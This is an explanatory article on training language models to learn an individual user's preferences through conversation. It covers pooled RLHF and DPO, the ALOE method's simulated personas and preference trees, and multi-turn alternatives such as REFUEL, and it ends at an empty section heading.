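# Training language models to learn one user's preferences through conversation

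## Why training on everyone's ratings misses the individual

Personalized alignment trains a language model to give replies that suit one particular user, while ordinary alignment trains it to give replies that people in general rate well. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Much of a chat assistant's behaviour comes from a later stage of training, in which developers collect people's judgments of sample replies and adjust the model toward the replies they prefer. The developers pool these judgments as if they all came from one person, even when one rater likes two-line replies and another likes a full page.

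Since about 2023, researchers have tried to remedy this by training the model to learn its current user's preferences during the conversation, either from what the user reveals in passing or by asking.

### How pooled comparisons train a chat model

The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied to GPT-3. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers gather good example replies and train the model to reproduce them. This training lowers −log π(y | x), where x is the conversation so far, y is the example reply, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y after x. Next, people compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement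 learning adjusts the chat model until it produces replies with high predicted reward.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Every reply y has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

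The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all preference pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. The formula has no variable for the person who made each choice.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning step maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and that problem has an exact solution: the best model's probability for y is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Solve this for r, put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the unknown constant of proportionality cancels, because only score differences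 matter. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

Here π_θ is the model in training and θ its adjustable weights. The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. E is the average over the preference pairs, and β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on each pair is log 2. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

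### What averaging does to a divided public

Suppose 60% of users want brief answers to some kind of question and 40% want long ones. (*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the same split for direct answers and answers with caveats.) If the raters are a representative sample of users and each votes for the length they prefer, the brief answer wins 60% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model reproduces this win rate when the brief answer's score is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the long one's.

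If the reference model writes brief and long answers equally often and β is 0.1, the exact solution above makes the odds of a brief answer 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The trained model then gives brief answers 98% of the time, whoever is asking, although only a modest majority of raters preferred them. About 60% of users get what they wanted. Raising β to 1 does not fix this, because the model still ignores who is asking. It writes a brief answer at random 60% of the time, and the share of satisfied users drops to 52%.

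The 40% lost out because nothing in x distinguished them from the 60%. If the model asks "short or detailed?" and users answer truthfully, it can give every one of them the right length, though this takes an extra turn. The loss function allows this because, once x includes the user's answer, a single reward function can rank brief above long after "short, please" and long above brief after "all the details".

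The same averaging happens in real populations, which do not divide so neatly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the single reward model that best fits pooled data reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Their lower bound on the mismatch between this model and a group's preferences rises as the group gets smaller and its tastes more distinctive. In a test with film reviews, the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about conciseness. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored length, although short, positive text would have pleased both groups.

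Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that following the majority's taste can fail even the average user, because comparisons record which reply people prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it. Suppose the 60% who prefer brief replies gain only 0.2 from brevity, on a utility scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40% lose 0.8. Long replies are then better on average. But if each person's choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of ten times the utility gap, the brief reply still wins 53% of comparisons, so pooled training favours it. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, every pooling method loses a substantial share of the achievable average utility in some cases. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their analysis, do worse than the best available method. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish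 how much satisfaction users of today's chat models lose.

### Inferring and asking

Users often leave their preferences out of the first message. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers who used a research agent, a program that searches for documents and writes a report. They examined 203 cases in which the user reworded the query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them the final query contained information that the first one lacked, and in 33% of those 176 the missing information included preferences, such as criteria for a comparison or the format of the answer. The 33% is not an estimate for queries in general, because there were only three users and the selection favours conversations in which the first answer disappointed. Wen and colleagues then removed details of this kind from benchmark queries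 and gave the shortened queries to three agents, including one built on GPT-5.4. The agents often filled the gaps with assumptions learned in training instead of asking. Their reports met the original need less well but were no less faithful to the cited documents.

Omissions like these are easy to overlook. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, whose wording can be read in more than one way, from underspecified ones, which are clear but leave out something needed to answer them well. For example, "Explain inflation to me" is clear but doesn't indicate how long the explanation should be. From here on, *hidden preferences* means what the user wants but has not said.

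Inferring means drawing conclusions about hidden preferences from what users say without being asked and how they say it. Asking, or *elicitation*, means having users reveal preferences by answering questions or choosing between options. *Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction* (Wu, Fung and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample conversation that contains both. A user in Los Angeles cheerfully announces that a painting is finished and asks for ideas for an afternoon out with a daughter. The assistant matches the lively tone, suggests an art exhibition, and asks how old the daughter is. She is 13, and the assistant later mentions a possible student discount.

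Inferring preferences requires no effort from the user, but it covers only what happens to come up, and a wrong guess can go unnoticed for several turns. Asking a question can bring up matters the user would never have mentioned, but it takes up a turn and relies on the user knowing the answer.

To train either skill, developers need conversations with many people whose preferences they already know, and such records are hard to obtain. Much of the research therefore uses substitutes. A *persona* is a written description of a user, including facts, traits and tastes. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays a user with a given persona or goal and has access to preferences the assistant cannot see. A *judge model* is a language model that scores replies in place of a human rater, often with access to the persona. Wu and colleagues use GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the judge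 model.

There are other ways to personalize a model. The simplest is to put a stored profile or excerpts from past chats into the prompt. This needs no training, but Gârbacea points out that long histories have to be shortened into summaries that lose detail. Developers can also fit a reward model to each user, though *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes such a model as hard to estimate reliably for one person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to infer it from a few of the person's choices. A third option is to train a small set of extra weights for each user, which changes behaviour more deeply than a prompt does but requires the operator to store separate weights for every customer. All of these methods need information about the user before they help, and someone starting a first chat hasn't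 supplied any. A model that learns through conversation can start without it, and what the model learns can be added to a profile afterwards.

### Where the idea came from

In October 2023, Li, Tamkin and colleagues proposed in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* that language models should interview their users. They called this framework generative active task elicitation (GATE). Without training a model, they prompted GPT-4 to question people in one of three styles: invented examples for the user to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open-ended questions. The questions covered which articles a person would like to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and which email addresses a program should accept as valid. After five minutes, GPT-4 predicted the person's verdicts on new cases, and they scored it by the probability it gave to the person's actual verdict.

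Across 388 participants and all the methods compared, the interviews beat a paragraph that users wrote about their own preferences in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions scored higher in every domain, though the moral domain had too few participants to establish the difference. Users generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing. The improvement was modest, and it was in predicting users' verdicts, which is a different task from writing better replies. The study also found two problems that persist in the field. People's accounts of their own preferences can be wrong, as when one participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". And when Li and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4 playing personas, the imitation worked for articles and email addresses but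 failed for moral judgments.

A month later, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) published evidence in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* that preference training may discourage models from asking questions. They took human conversations from emotional support, language teaching and charity fundraising, and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next turn at each point. Its turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a follow-up question, a request for clarification or an acknowledgment. To look for the cause, they trained the open model Mistral 7B and tested it at ten points during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and ten during preference training (DPO). Agreement between the model and humans about when to ask a follow-up question did not change with more SFT, but fell with more DPO (a correlation of −0.70). Agreement about clarifications and acknowledgments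 also fell with more DPO.

Follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns after SFT to 16% after DPO, but the margins of error overlap, and clarifications and acknowledgments became more frequent. The training data offer a plausible explanation for any decline. In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used for DPO, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, against 18.4% of rejected ones. Someone rating a single reply sees a question as a missing answer, because its benefit comes a turn later, after the rating. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more raised follow-ups from 11% of its turns to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%, but its agreement with the humans on where to place them improved only a little.

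Later models vary in how readily they ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten now-dated models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on factual questions with several possible readings. Most recognized an ambiguous question 60 to 80% of the time when the prompt asked them to judge ambiguity. When told just to answer, even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so in only about 5% of cases. *LHAW* (2026) studied long tasks in which agents could consult a simulated user. It found that GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models were the most likely to clarify too little. Training and set-up can evidently change how readily a model asks, but a model that asks freely still has to choose the right question.

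Wu and colleagues proposed in October 2024 that models should "interact to align". Their project, ALOE, focuses on inferring a user's unspoken preferences over several turns and fitting replies to them. It uses the familiar SFT followed by DPO, but builds its preference pairs differently. The preferred reply is one that another model has tailored to what a particular simulated user has revealed so far, and the rejected reply is written without that knowledge. Work on training models to ask questions goes back further. Su and Cardie cite datasets of clarifying questions from as early as 2019, and work from 2023 that trained models to write such questions for ambiguous inputs. Some months before ALOE, *STaR-GATE* (2024) trained models to ask about a user's preferences.

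## Building simulated users and a tree of paired replies

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write both sides of every conversation in ALOE's training data. They invented a set of users and had each one chat for up to ten turns. Every turn supplied one preference pair.

### Inventing the users

Wu and colleagues found that existing collections of personas contained too little about personality to guide a long conversation, so they built two pools of their own, one of profiles and one of personalities. A profile lists eight to ten everyday facts about someone, such as age, hobbies and family, and a personality lists eight to ten traits, such as introversion. The researchers kept the two separate because they expected the facts to determine what a person talks about and the traits to determine how they talk about it.

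They built each pool in the same way. For profiles, the steps were:

1. Write 20 seed profiles by hand.
2. Pick five profiles at random from the pool, show them to GPT-4o as examples, and have it write 20 new ones.
3. Convert every profile into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Compare each new profile with those already in the pool. Discard it if its highest similarity to any of them exceeds 0.6, and otherwise add it.
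5. Repeat from step 2 until hardly any new profiles pass.

The measure in step 4 is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A value of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. A new profile fails if it comes too close to a single existing one, however much it differs from the rest, so passing gets harder as the pool fills. Profiles ran dry at 330 and personalities at 71. The filter removes near-duplicates, but it can't supply kinds of people that GPT-4o never thinks to write, and nothing in the procedure ties the pool to the make-up of a real population.

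Any profile can go with any personality, which makes 330 × 71 = 23,430 possible personas. Wu and colleagues drew 3,310 of them at random, so on average each profile appears in ten personas and each personality in 47. A model trained on the same profile with both a talkative and a grumpy personality may learn which differences come from temperament. But the personas are less varied than one might expect from their number, because Wu and colleagues filtered for similarity within each pool and not among the finished combinations. Random pairing also produces some mismatches, so they had to instruct the simulated user to ignore pronouns in the personality that conflicted with the gender in the profile.

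### Four jobs for one model

GPT-4o does four jobs at every turn, with different instructions and different information for each.

- **The simulated user** has the whole persona and writes the next message. Wu and colleagues instruct it to disclose only part of the profile in each round, to chat as if with a friend, and not to ask for advice all the time.
- **The extractor** has the conversation and the whole persona. It copies out those parts of the persona that the user's own messages have revealed.
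- **The preferred writer** has the user's message and the extract. It works out what this user would probably like and writes a concise reply to suit, without mentioning its reasoning.
- **The rejected writer** has only the user's message.

The simulated user must be reticent, because someone who gives a whole biography in the first message leaves nothing to infer later. The extractor limits the preferred writer to roughly what an attentive listener could know. Giving the writer the full persona would be simpler, but its replies would then draw on facts the user had never mentioned, and a model trained to reproduce them would learn to make up details about strangers.

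It does so imperfectly, because the extractor can already see the persona's traits. A curt message is easier to read as shyness when "introverted" is on the list. Some extracts may therefore include traits that a reader without the persona could not have spotted, and the trained model then has to guess them. As a safeguard, the extractor is instructed to infer only what is obvious and to write "None" when no trait shows.

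### One persona through three turns

Maureen is an invented user. In her profile, she is a 67-year-old retired bus driver who grows tomatoes on an allotment, has a bad knee, looks after her grandson on Fridays and is learning the accordion. (An ALOE profile would contain a few more facts.) In her personality description, she is talkative, self-mocking, curious and fond of thorough explanations. Her first three turns might produce the following data, assuming the extractor reads her latest message as well as the earlier ones.

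| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Her tomato leaves have turned yellow, and no doubt she has killed the plants again | Why do the bottom ones go first? Also, hauling watering cans is murder on her knee | A hose sounds good, and her grandson can help when he comes on Friday |
| Extract | Grows tomatoes; self-mocking | The same, plus bad knee and curious | The same, plus looks after her grandson on Fridays |
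| Preferred reply | A joke, one likely cause, and a question about watering | Two sentences: the plant moves nutrients from old leaves to new ones, and a drip hose would spare her knee | One small job for the boy |
| Rejected reply | A list of eight causes with treatments | A question about what "the bottom ones" are, and general advice on knee pain | General tips on children and garden hoses |
| Continued reply | The rejected one | The preferred one | The preferred one |

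After turn 1, the rejected reply is randomly chosen, so Maureen reads the list of eight causes and never sees the joke. Her second message responds to that list. The accordion has not come up by turn 3, so the preferred reply cannot refer to it.

For each turn i, the dataset stores the message mᵢ, the continued reply sᵢ, the preferred reply pᵢ and the rejected reply rᵢ. The continued reply is always the same as pᵢ or rᵢ, but it is stored separately so that the history can be reconstructed. When a model trains on Maureen's third pair, the conversation so far consists of her first message (m₁), the list (s₁), her second message (m₂), the hose suggestion (s₂) and her third message (m₃). The model learns to favour p₃ over r₃ given that conversation.

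The method works because this record leaves out the extract. The preferred writer had that summary of what Maureen had revealed, while the model in training has only the conversation. To produce a similar reply, the model must identify what she has revealed, as the extractor did, and then write the reply, both without access to the persona.

### The shape of the tree

A *preference tree* is a multi-turn conversation stored with alternative replies at each turn, at least one of which is continued. ALOE picks one reply at random at each turn and continues only from that one. Each of its trees is therefore a single conversation with one unanswered reply at every turn, so ten turns give ten pairs of replies.

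Continuing both replies would produce far more. Turn 1 has one pair, but each of its replies would lead to a new message and a new pair, so turn 2 would have two pairs, turn 3 four, and turn k 2^(k−1). Over ten turns that makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 pairs

Each pair requires four calls to GPT-4o, one for each job. ALOE's tree requires 40 calls per persona, while the full tree would require 4,092. For all 3,310 personas, the totals are about 132,000 calls for ALOE's tree and 13.5 million for the full tree.

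Besides saving resources, random continuation gives the model practice at adapting to a user after a poor start, because on average half of the earlier assistant turns in a history are generic. It also makes imitating those turns a less reliable shortcut. If every history contained only preferred replies, a model could produce another one by copying the tone of the assistant's earlier turns, with little attention to the user.

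This design creates a mismatch between training and use late in a conversation. A deployed model writes all the assistant's turns itself, so if training has worked, its histories consist of tailored replies. Such histories are rare in ALOE's training data. At turn 10, the chance that all nine earlier replies are the preferred ones is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so about six of the 3,310 conversations would have such a history.

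The data also include the user's response to only one reply in each pair. At turn 1, the preferred reply asks Maureen how she waters her plants. Her answer might have brought up the knee, the cans and the grandson all at once, but the conversation continued from the other reply, a list of causes. If it had continued from the question instead, her response to the list would be missing. Each label therefore reflects how well a reply suits what the user has already revealed. It doesn't reflect what the reply would lead the user to reveal next, which is most of the value of a question.

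### Other rules for growing a tree

Developers can also use a rule to choose which reply to continue. In *UltraInteract*, a dataset of about 86,000 problems in mathematics, coding and logic, the conversation continues only from incorrect answers. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, sampled one correct and one incorrect attempt at each turn. After the incorrect attempt, a Python interpreter runs any code and returns the output or an error message. GPT-4, which is given the reference solution, then plays the user and points out the mistake, and the model tries again, for up to five turns in total. Of the 72,583 trajectories with this kind of interaction, 53% ended after one turn and 21% reached the limit.

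Continuing only the rejected replies suits problems with a right answer, because a right answer finishes the task, while the model can learn from feedback on a wrong one. A chat, however, continues after a good reply. If ALOE continued only its rejected replies, every history would consist of generic answers, and none would match real use.

UltraInteract's labels also have a firmer basis, because Yuan and colleagues used only problems with known solutions and could check each attempt. They contrast this with open-ended conversation, where preferences are ambiguous. They discarded attempts that failed a Python syntax check, to keep the model from telling good and bad attempts apart by surface flaws. For the hardest problems, where even repeated sampling from stronger models produced no correct attempt, they gave the model the reference answer and had it write a solution that led to it. ALOE's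 preferred writer also uses information that the trained model will lack, but there is no answer key for checking whether its reply suits Maureen.

People can also write the conversations. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) released *OpenAssistant Conversations*, a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. More than 13,500 volunteers took part in the project, and people wrote all but 8,576 of the messages. Working on one small task at a time, volunteers could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant or the user, rate a message, or rank competing assistant replies. The conversation trees can branch after any message, so one assistant reply may have several user responses, whereas ALOE's simulated user gives only one.

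Writing trees by hand takes a lot of work. Volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks, and the project produced 10,968 finished trees averaging 8.4 messages each. That is about 57 tasks per finished tree, although some of the tasks went into unfinished trees. Another 52,159 trees contain only an opening prompt.

Mixed preferences are a bigger obstacle than scale to using these trees for personalization. The project assigned each step as a separate task, so what reads like one person's conversation may come from several contributors with different tastes. Kilcher and colleagues then used a voting method to merge the annotators' rankings into one order, which produced the kind of pooled preference that ALOE was meant to move away from. The pool is also unbalanced, since a small group of very active users contributed a large share of the data.

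### A label that no user assigned

ALOE's trees follow one simulated user throughout, but that user never compares the two replies and sees only the one that continues the conversation. A reply is labeled preferred because the preferred writer wrote it, so the label stays the same even if GPT-4o misjudges what a talkative ex-driver would enjoy or the generic reply suits her better. People checked the 100 personas that Wu and colleagues set aside for their benchmark, but the training labels were assigned automatically.

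The two writers differ in more than the information they have about the user. Wu and colleagues instruct the preferred writer to be concise, while the rejected writer gets only the message and, as they describe it, no such instruction. The rejected writer also lacks the earlier conversation, whereas the preferred writer in the extract gets at least a summary of the user. In Maureen's second turn, the rejected writer can't identify "the bottom ones". Any assistant given the previous message could identify them, even with no information about her tastes.

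The preferred reply may therefore win for three reasons, and its advantage in score is roughly their sum:

r(x, p) − r(x, r) = style + continuity + personal fit

Here x is the conversation so far. DPO lowers its loss by increasing the total advantage, without separating personal fit from the other parts. If brevity alone creates a gap of 2, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the preferred reply an 88% chance of winning before personal fit adds anything. A model that had only learned to write short, friendly, on-topic replies could therefore order most of the pairs correctly without any information about the users.

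For some users, the instruction works against the purpose. Maureen likes thorough explanations, so the two-sentence answer at turn 2 may suit her less than a full account of how tomato plants redistribute nutrients, but the pair still trains the model to favour the shorter answer.

Wu and colleagues tested the quality of their pairs by fine-tuning one copy of each model on the preferred replies and another on the rejected ones. The first copy scored 9 to 12% higher for all four models they tried. This confirms that the two sets of replies differ in a way that affects the score, but it doesn't identify the difference, because the judge model, GPT-4o again, was instructed to reward replies for being concise and engaging as well as for fitting the persona.

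There is an easy partial fix for this problem. If both writers received the conversation and the same length instruction, but only one received the extract, most of the remaining difference between their replies would come from knowledge of the user. A stricter version would give the writer of the rejected reply an extract from another persona. That extract would have to contain traits but no facts, because a reply that asks about a dog Maureen doesn't own would be easy to reject for the wrong reason.

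Human judges can also replace the automatic labels, as in *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which covers conversations that mix text and images. Language models with tools for making, editing and finding pictures first built the trees. At each turn they proposed ten follow-up questions, of which one to three were usually kept, and more than ten answers to each question, of which two to four were kept. Thirty full-time annotators then rated the pruned conversations on nine criteria. Four criteria, including text quality and coherence with the context, apply to single turns. The other five, including completeness and whether the assistant recognized the crucial steps, apply to the whole conversation. The dataset contains 32,459 sets of annotations.

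Chen and colleagues also had language models rate the material. The models agreed with the human annotators only about 60% of the time on single turns, and markedly less often on whole conversations. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human scores at an average of 0.24 for turns and 0.15 for conversations. These figures can't be applied to ALOE, because judging images differs from judging small talk and newer models may do better. But they make it risky to assume that the replies GPT-4o rates higher are the ones a person would prefer.

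InterMT labels both single turns and whole conversations, so its results bear on another of ALOE's choices, labeling only single turns. Chen and colleagues found that replies that scored well on their own could still form a conversation that drifted from the user's intention and left out important steps, which turn labels alone don't record. However, models trained to predict human choices did better with turn labels than with conversation labels. A predictor trained on whole conversations transferred to single turns more easily than the reverse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overall preferences being more stable, while the preference at any one turn depends heavily on context. Predictors trained on the first few turns could also predict choices at later ones, and they improved with more training turns, but the benefit shrank as the later turns got further away. Turn labels therefore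 seem a reasonable basis for training if someone also checks how the whole conversation turned out.

Even these human labels would not give ALOE the information it needs, because the annotators rated conversations between machines for general quality. They could establish that a reply was clear, coherent and complete, but only Maureen could judge whether it was right for her. Measuring that requires real users who judge their own conversations.

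### How varied the users must be

A model that is supposed to adapt to anyone also has to train on users who differ in the right ways. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, offers a mathematical account of what those ways are. It assumes that user i's score for reply y in conversation x has the form

Rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

The function φ describes each reply by J numbers, which might measure features such as brevity and warmth. The system has to learn φ, which is the same for all users. The weights in the vector λᵢ indicate how much user i values each feature.

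Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, and two users with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They have opposite preferences about length, but neither cares about warmth, so we can't learn which replies are warm from their choices, however many comparisons they make. Adding a third user with weights (0, 1) solves this. Kang expresses this through the matrix G, the average of λᵢλᵢᵀ over all users. For the first two users, G's diagonal entries are 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth. With the third, they are 2/3 and 1/3. When G has full rank, every feature and every combination of features matters to at least one user. This condition is enough for Kang's result but stricter than necessary, because a feature that never changes which reply is best for anyone can be ignored.

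The result concerns regret, the total satisfaction that users lose when the system recommends something other than their best reply. If the users are diverse enough, a simple learner that always relies on its current best estimate keeps regret below a fixed ceiling however long the system runs. If they aren't, regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The gap between the two cases can widen slowly, since a logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. When the system learns from stored comparisons, the number of comparisons needed to bring the expected regret below ε grows only with log(1/ε), so each further tenfold reduction requires about the same amount of additional data.

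Kang presents diversity as both necessary and sufficient, but the case for necessity looks weak. The proofs assume that each user's best reply beats the next best by some fixed margin, and that the possible models form a closed and bounded set. These assumptions seem to guarantee the diversity condition on their own. The condition could fail only if rival models' predicted scores came ever closer to every user's true scores while the models still recommended worse replies. A fixed margin prevents this, because a small enough error can't change which reply scores highest. The theorem on stored comparisons relies on the same assumptions and doesn't list diversity among them. The theory is more convincing as an explanation of why varied users help than as a test of whether a dataset is diverse enough.

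The setting also differs from ALOE's. Kang's system serves a fixed set of users and can always identify the one choosing, so it can estimate each user's weights over many rounds, whereas ALOE's model has only ten turns with each new user. In Kang's online simulation, ten users with ten features made choices for 400,000 rounds. Regret flattened early, as predicted, but each setting was run only once, and every run used the same artificial instance, which Kang had checked for diversity.

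The idea that directions of difference matter more than the number of users applies to ALOE's 3,310 personas. If tastes in conversational style depend only on personality, the pool contains at most 71 distinct sets of style weights, however many profiles it has. It may contain far fewer, because a persona affects training only through the replies that GPT-4o writes for it. If GPT-4o writes the same brief, cheerful preferred reply for the grump and the chatterbox, the two count as one user. One could check this directly by sending the same message with extracts from different personas and measuring how much the preferred replies change.

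## Training on the tree, turn by turn

Wu and colleagues train each model on ALOE's conversations with SFT and then DPO. Both stages treat every turn as a separate exercise.

### The two losses

Let xᵢ be the conversation so far at turn i, ending with the newest message mᵢ. For a conversation of K turns (here ten), SFT minimizes

L_SFT(θ) = −Σᵢ₌₁ᴷ log π_θ(pᵢ | xᵢ)

At Maureen's second turn, x₂ includes the list of eight causes, but the loss trains the model to write only the preferred answer p₂.

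Wu and colleagues mix in examples from CodeActInstruct, a dataset in which a model solves tasks by interacting with a software environment over several turns. They do this because training on small talk alone might weaken their model's general problem-solving ability.

The second stage applies the general DPO loss at each turn and adds up the results:

L_DPO(θ) = −Σᵢ₌₁ᴷ log σ( β log( π_θ(pᵢ | xᵢ) / π_ref(pᵢ | xᵢ) ) − β log( π_θ(rᵢ | xᵢ) / π_ref(rᵢ | xᵢ) ) )

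Wu and colleagues' paper omits the leading minus sign from this formula. Minimizing the printed version would train the model to favour the generic replies, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +0.5 for the preferred reply at some turn and −0.3 for the rejected one. With ALOE's β of 0.9, the loss for that turn is

−log σ(0.9 × (0.5 + 0.3)) = −log σ(0.72) ≈ −log 0.67 ≈ 0.40

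The loss started at log 2, or about 0.69. The preferred reply is now 1.65 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected reply is 0.74 times as probable. Both changes are small per token, which is a word or part of a word. If the preferred reply has 40 tokens, each has become about 1% more probable on average.

Both stages use a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with a linear schedule and a batch size of 48. SFT makes three passes through the data and DPO makes one. If a batch contains 48 whole conversations, as the sum over turns suggests, the DPO stage updates the model only about 69 times. The high β also limits how much DPO changes the model. The loss on a pair drops to 0.1 once the two log-ratios differ by 2.5. With β at 0.1, they would have to differ by 22.5.

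### What the pairs leave out

The pairs give the model practice at inferring traits and tailoring replies to them, but they can't teach it which questions are worth asking. The labels don't account for what a reply would lead the user to reveal, and because the histories are fixed, a better reply at turn 1 doesn't change x₂. The model may still learn to ask questions, because GPT-4o's tailored replies contain some, but it would learn this by imitating GPT-4o, not from evidence of which questions help.

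Fixed data also can't correct habits that the model develops during training. For example, the model might start asking about family in every reply. No stored conversation includes a user growing tired of this, so no pair discourages it. Statisticians call this difference between the situations in training and in use *covariate shift*. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect and proposed a method that also gives credit for later consequences.

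### Comparing whole conversations

The simplest way to credit a question for what follows is to compare two complete conversations. Developers can add up the log-ratios of all the assistant's replies in each and put the totals into the DPO formula:

L(θ) = −log σ( β Σᵢ log( π_θ(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ⁺) / π_ref(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ⁺) ) − β Σᵢ log( π_θ(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ⁻) / π_ref(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ⁻) ) )

Here y⁺ and x⁺ are the replies and histories in the better conversation, and y⁻ and x⁻ are those in the worse one. If Maureen's conversation goes better after the watering question, training makes that question more probable, along with everything else the assistant wrote in that conversation.

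This extension is approximate. In ordinary DPO, the unknown constant cancels because both replies follow the same x, but two whole conversations have different histories from turn 2 onward, so their constants differ and don't cancel. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) likewise calls the DPO loss ill-suited to several turns and derives a replacement, DMPO, for agents that carry out tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists DMPO beside SDPO, which applies the preference loss to key segments of an interaction.

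Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, avoids the problem by comparing two replies to the same history and scoring each by how its conversation ends:

1. Pick a turn at random and have the current model converse with a simulated user up to that point.
2. Sample two replies, y and y′, to the same history x.
3. Continue the conversation separately from each reply, with the current model as the assistant.
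4. Score the two finished conversations with a reward model, giving R and R′.
5. Update the model by minimizing the loss below.

[ (1/η) ( log( π_θ(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − log( π_θ(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x) ) ) − (R − R′) ]²

Here π_t is the model that produced the conversations, and η controls the size of the update. DPO uses only which reply won, while this loss also uses how much higher it scored. Suppose the conversation that starts with the watering question scores 0.8 and the one that starts with the list scores 0.5. With η at 1, the loss is zero when the odds of the question against the list have risen by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35. A single comparison is noisy, because Maureen might have mentioned her knee anyway, but the difference in scores is correct on average.

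Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in this way on prompts from UltraInteract, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained and untrained models' replies over five turns, starting from 500 test prompts. Some of the baselines use the same type of loss, so we can separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the average share of comparisons the trained model won.

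| | Stored histories | Histories from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the last turn only | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Training on any turn, scored by the finished conversation | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Each change adds about 2.5 percentage points. With 500 prompts, the win rate at a single turn has a margin of error of about 4 points, so these differences are only suggestive. However, DPO also improved with either change. The variant closest to ALOE's, which used DPO on stored pairs of replies but only at the last turn, won 45.8% of comparisons, worse than no training. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 61.2% without this training, but REFUEL's much smaller model beat it on turns 4 and 5.

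Looking ahead from stored histories can also do worse than training on the last turn alone. In another experiment, the user's questions came from the dataset and stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote. On UltraInteract, training on any turn from stored histories won 34.4% of comparisons, against 70.4% for training on the last turn and 79.6% for REFUEL. None of these experiments tested personalization, because the reward model rated general quality. Using REFUEL for personalization would require a judge model with access to the persona.

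ALOE's existing tree can't supply the comparisons REFUEL needs, because it continues the conversation from only one reply at each turn. In a ten-turn conversation, REFUEL has to generate an average of 15.5 assistant turns for each new comparison, while ALOE gets a comparison from every turn. REFUEL also needs new conversations as the model changes.

Gao and colleagues' performance guarantee covers only alternatives that the current model already tries. If the model asks questions in 2% of its replies, about 96% of sampled pairs contain no question, so it has little chance to learn that questions help. SFT on replies that contain questions is therefore still a useful first step.

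### Rewarding an accurate profile and a fitting reply

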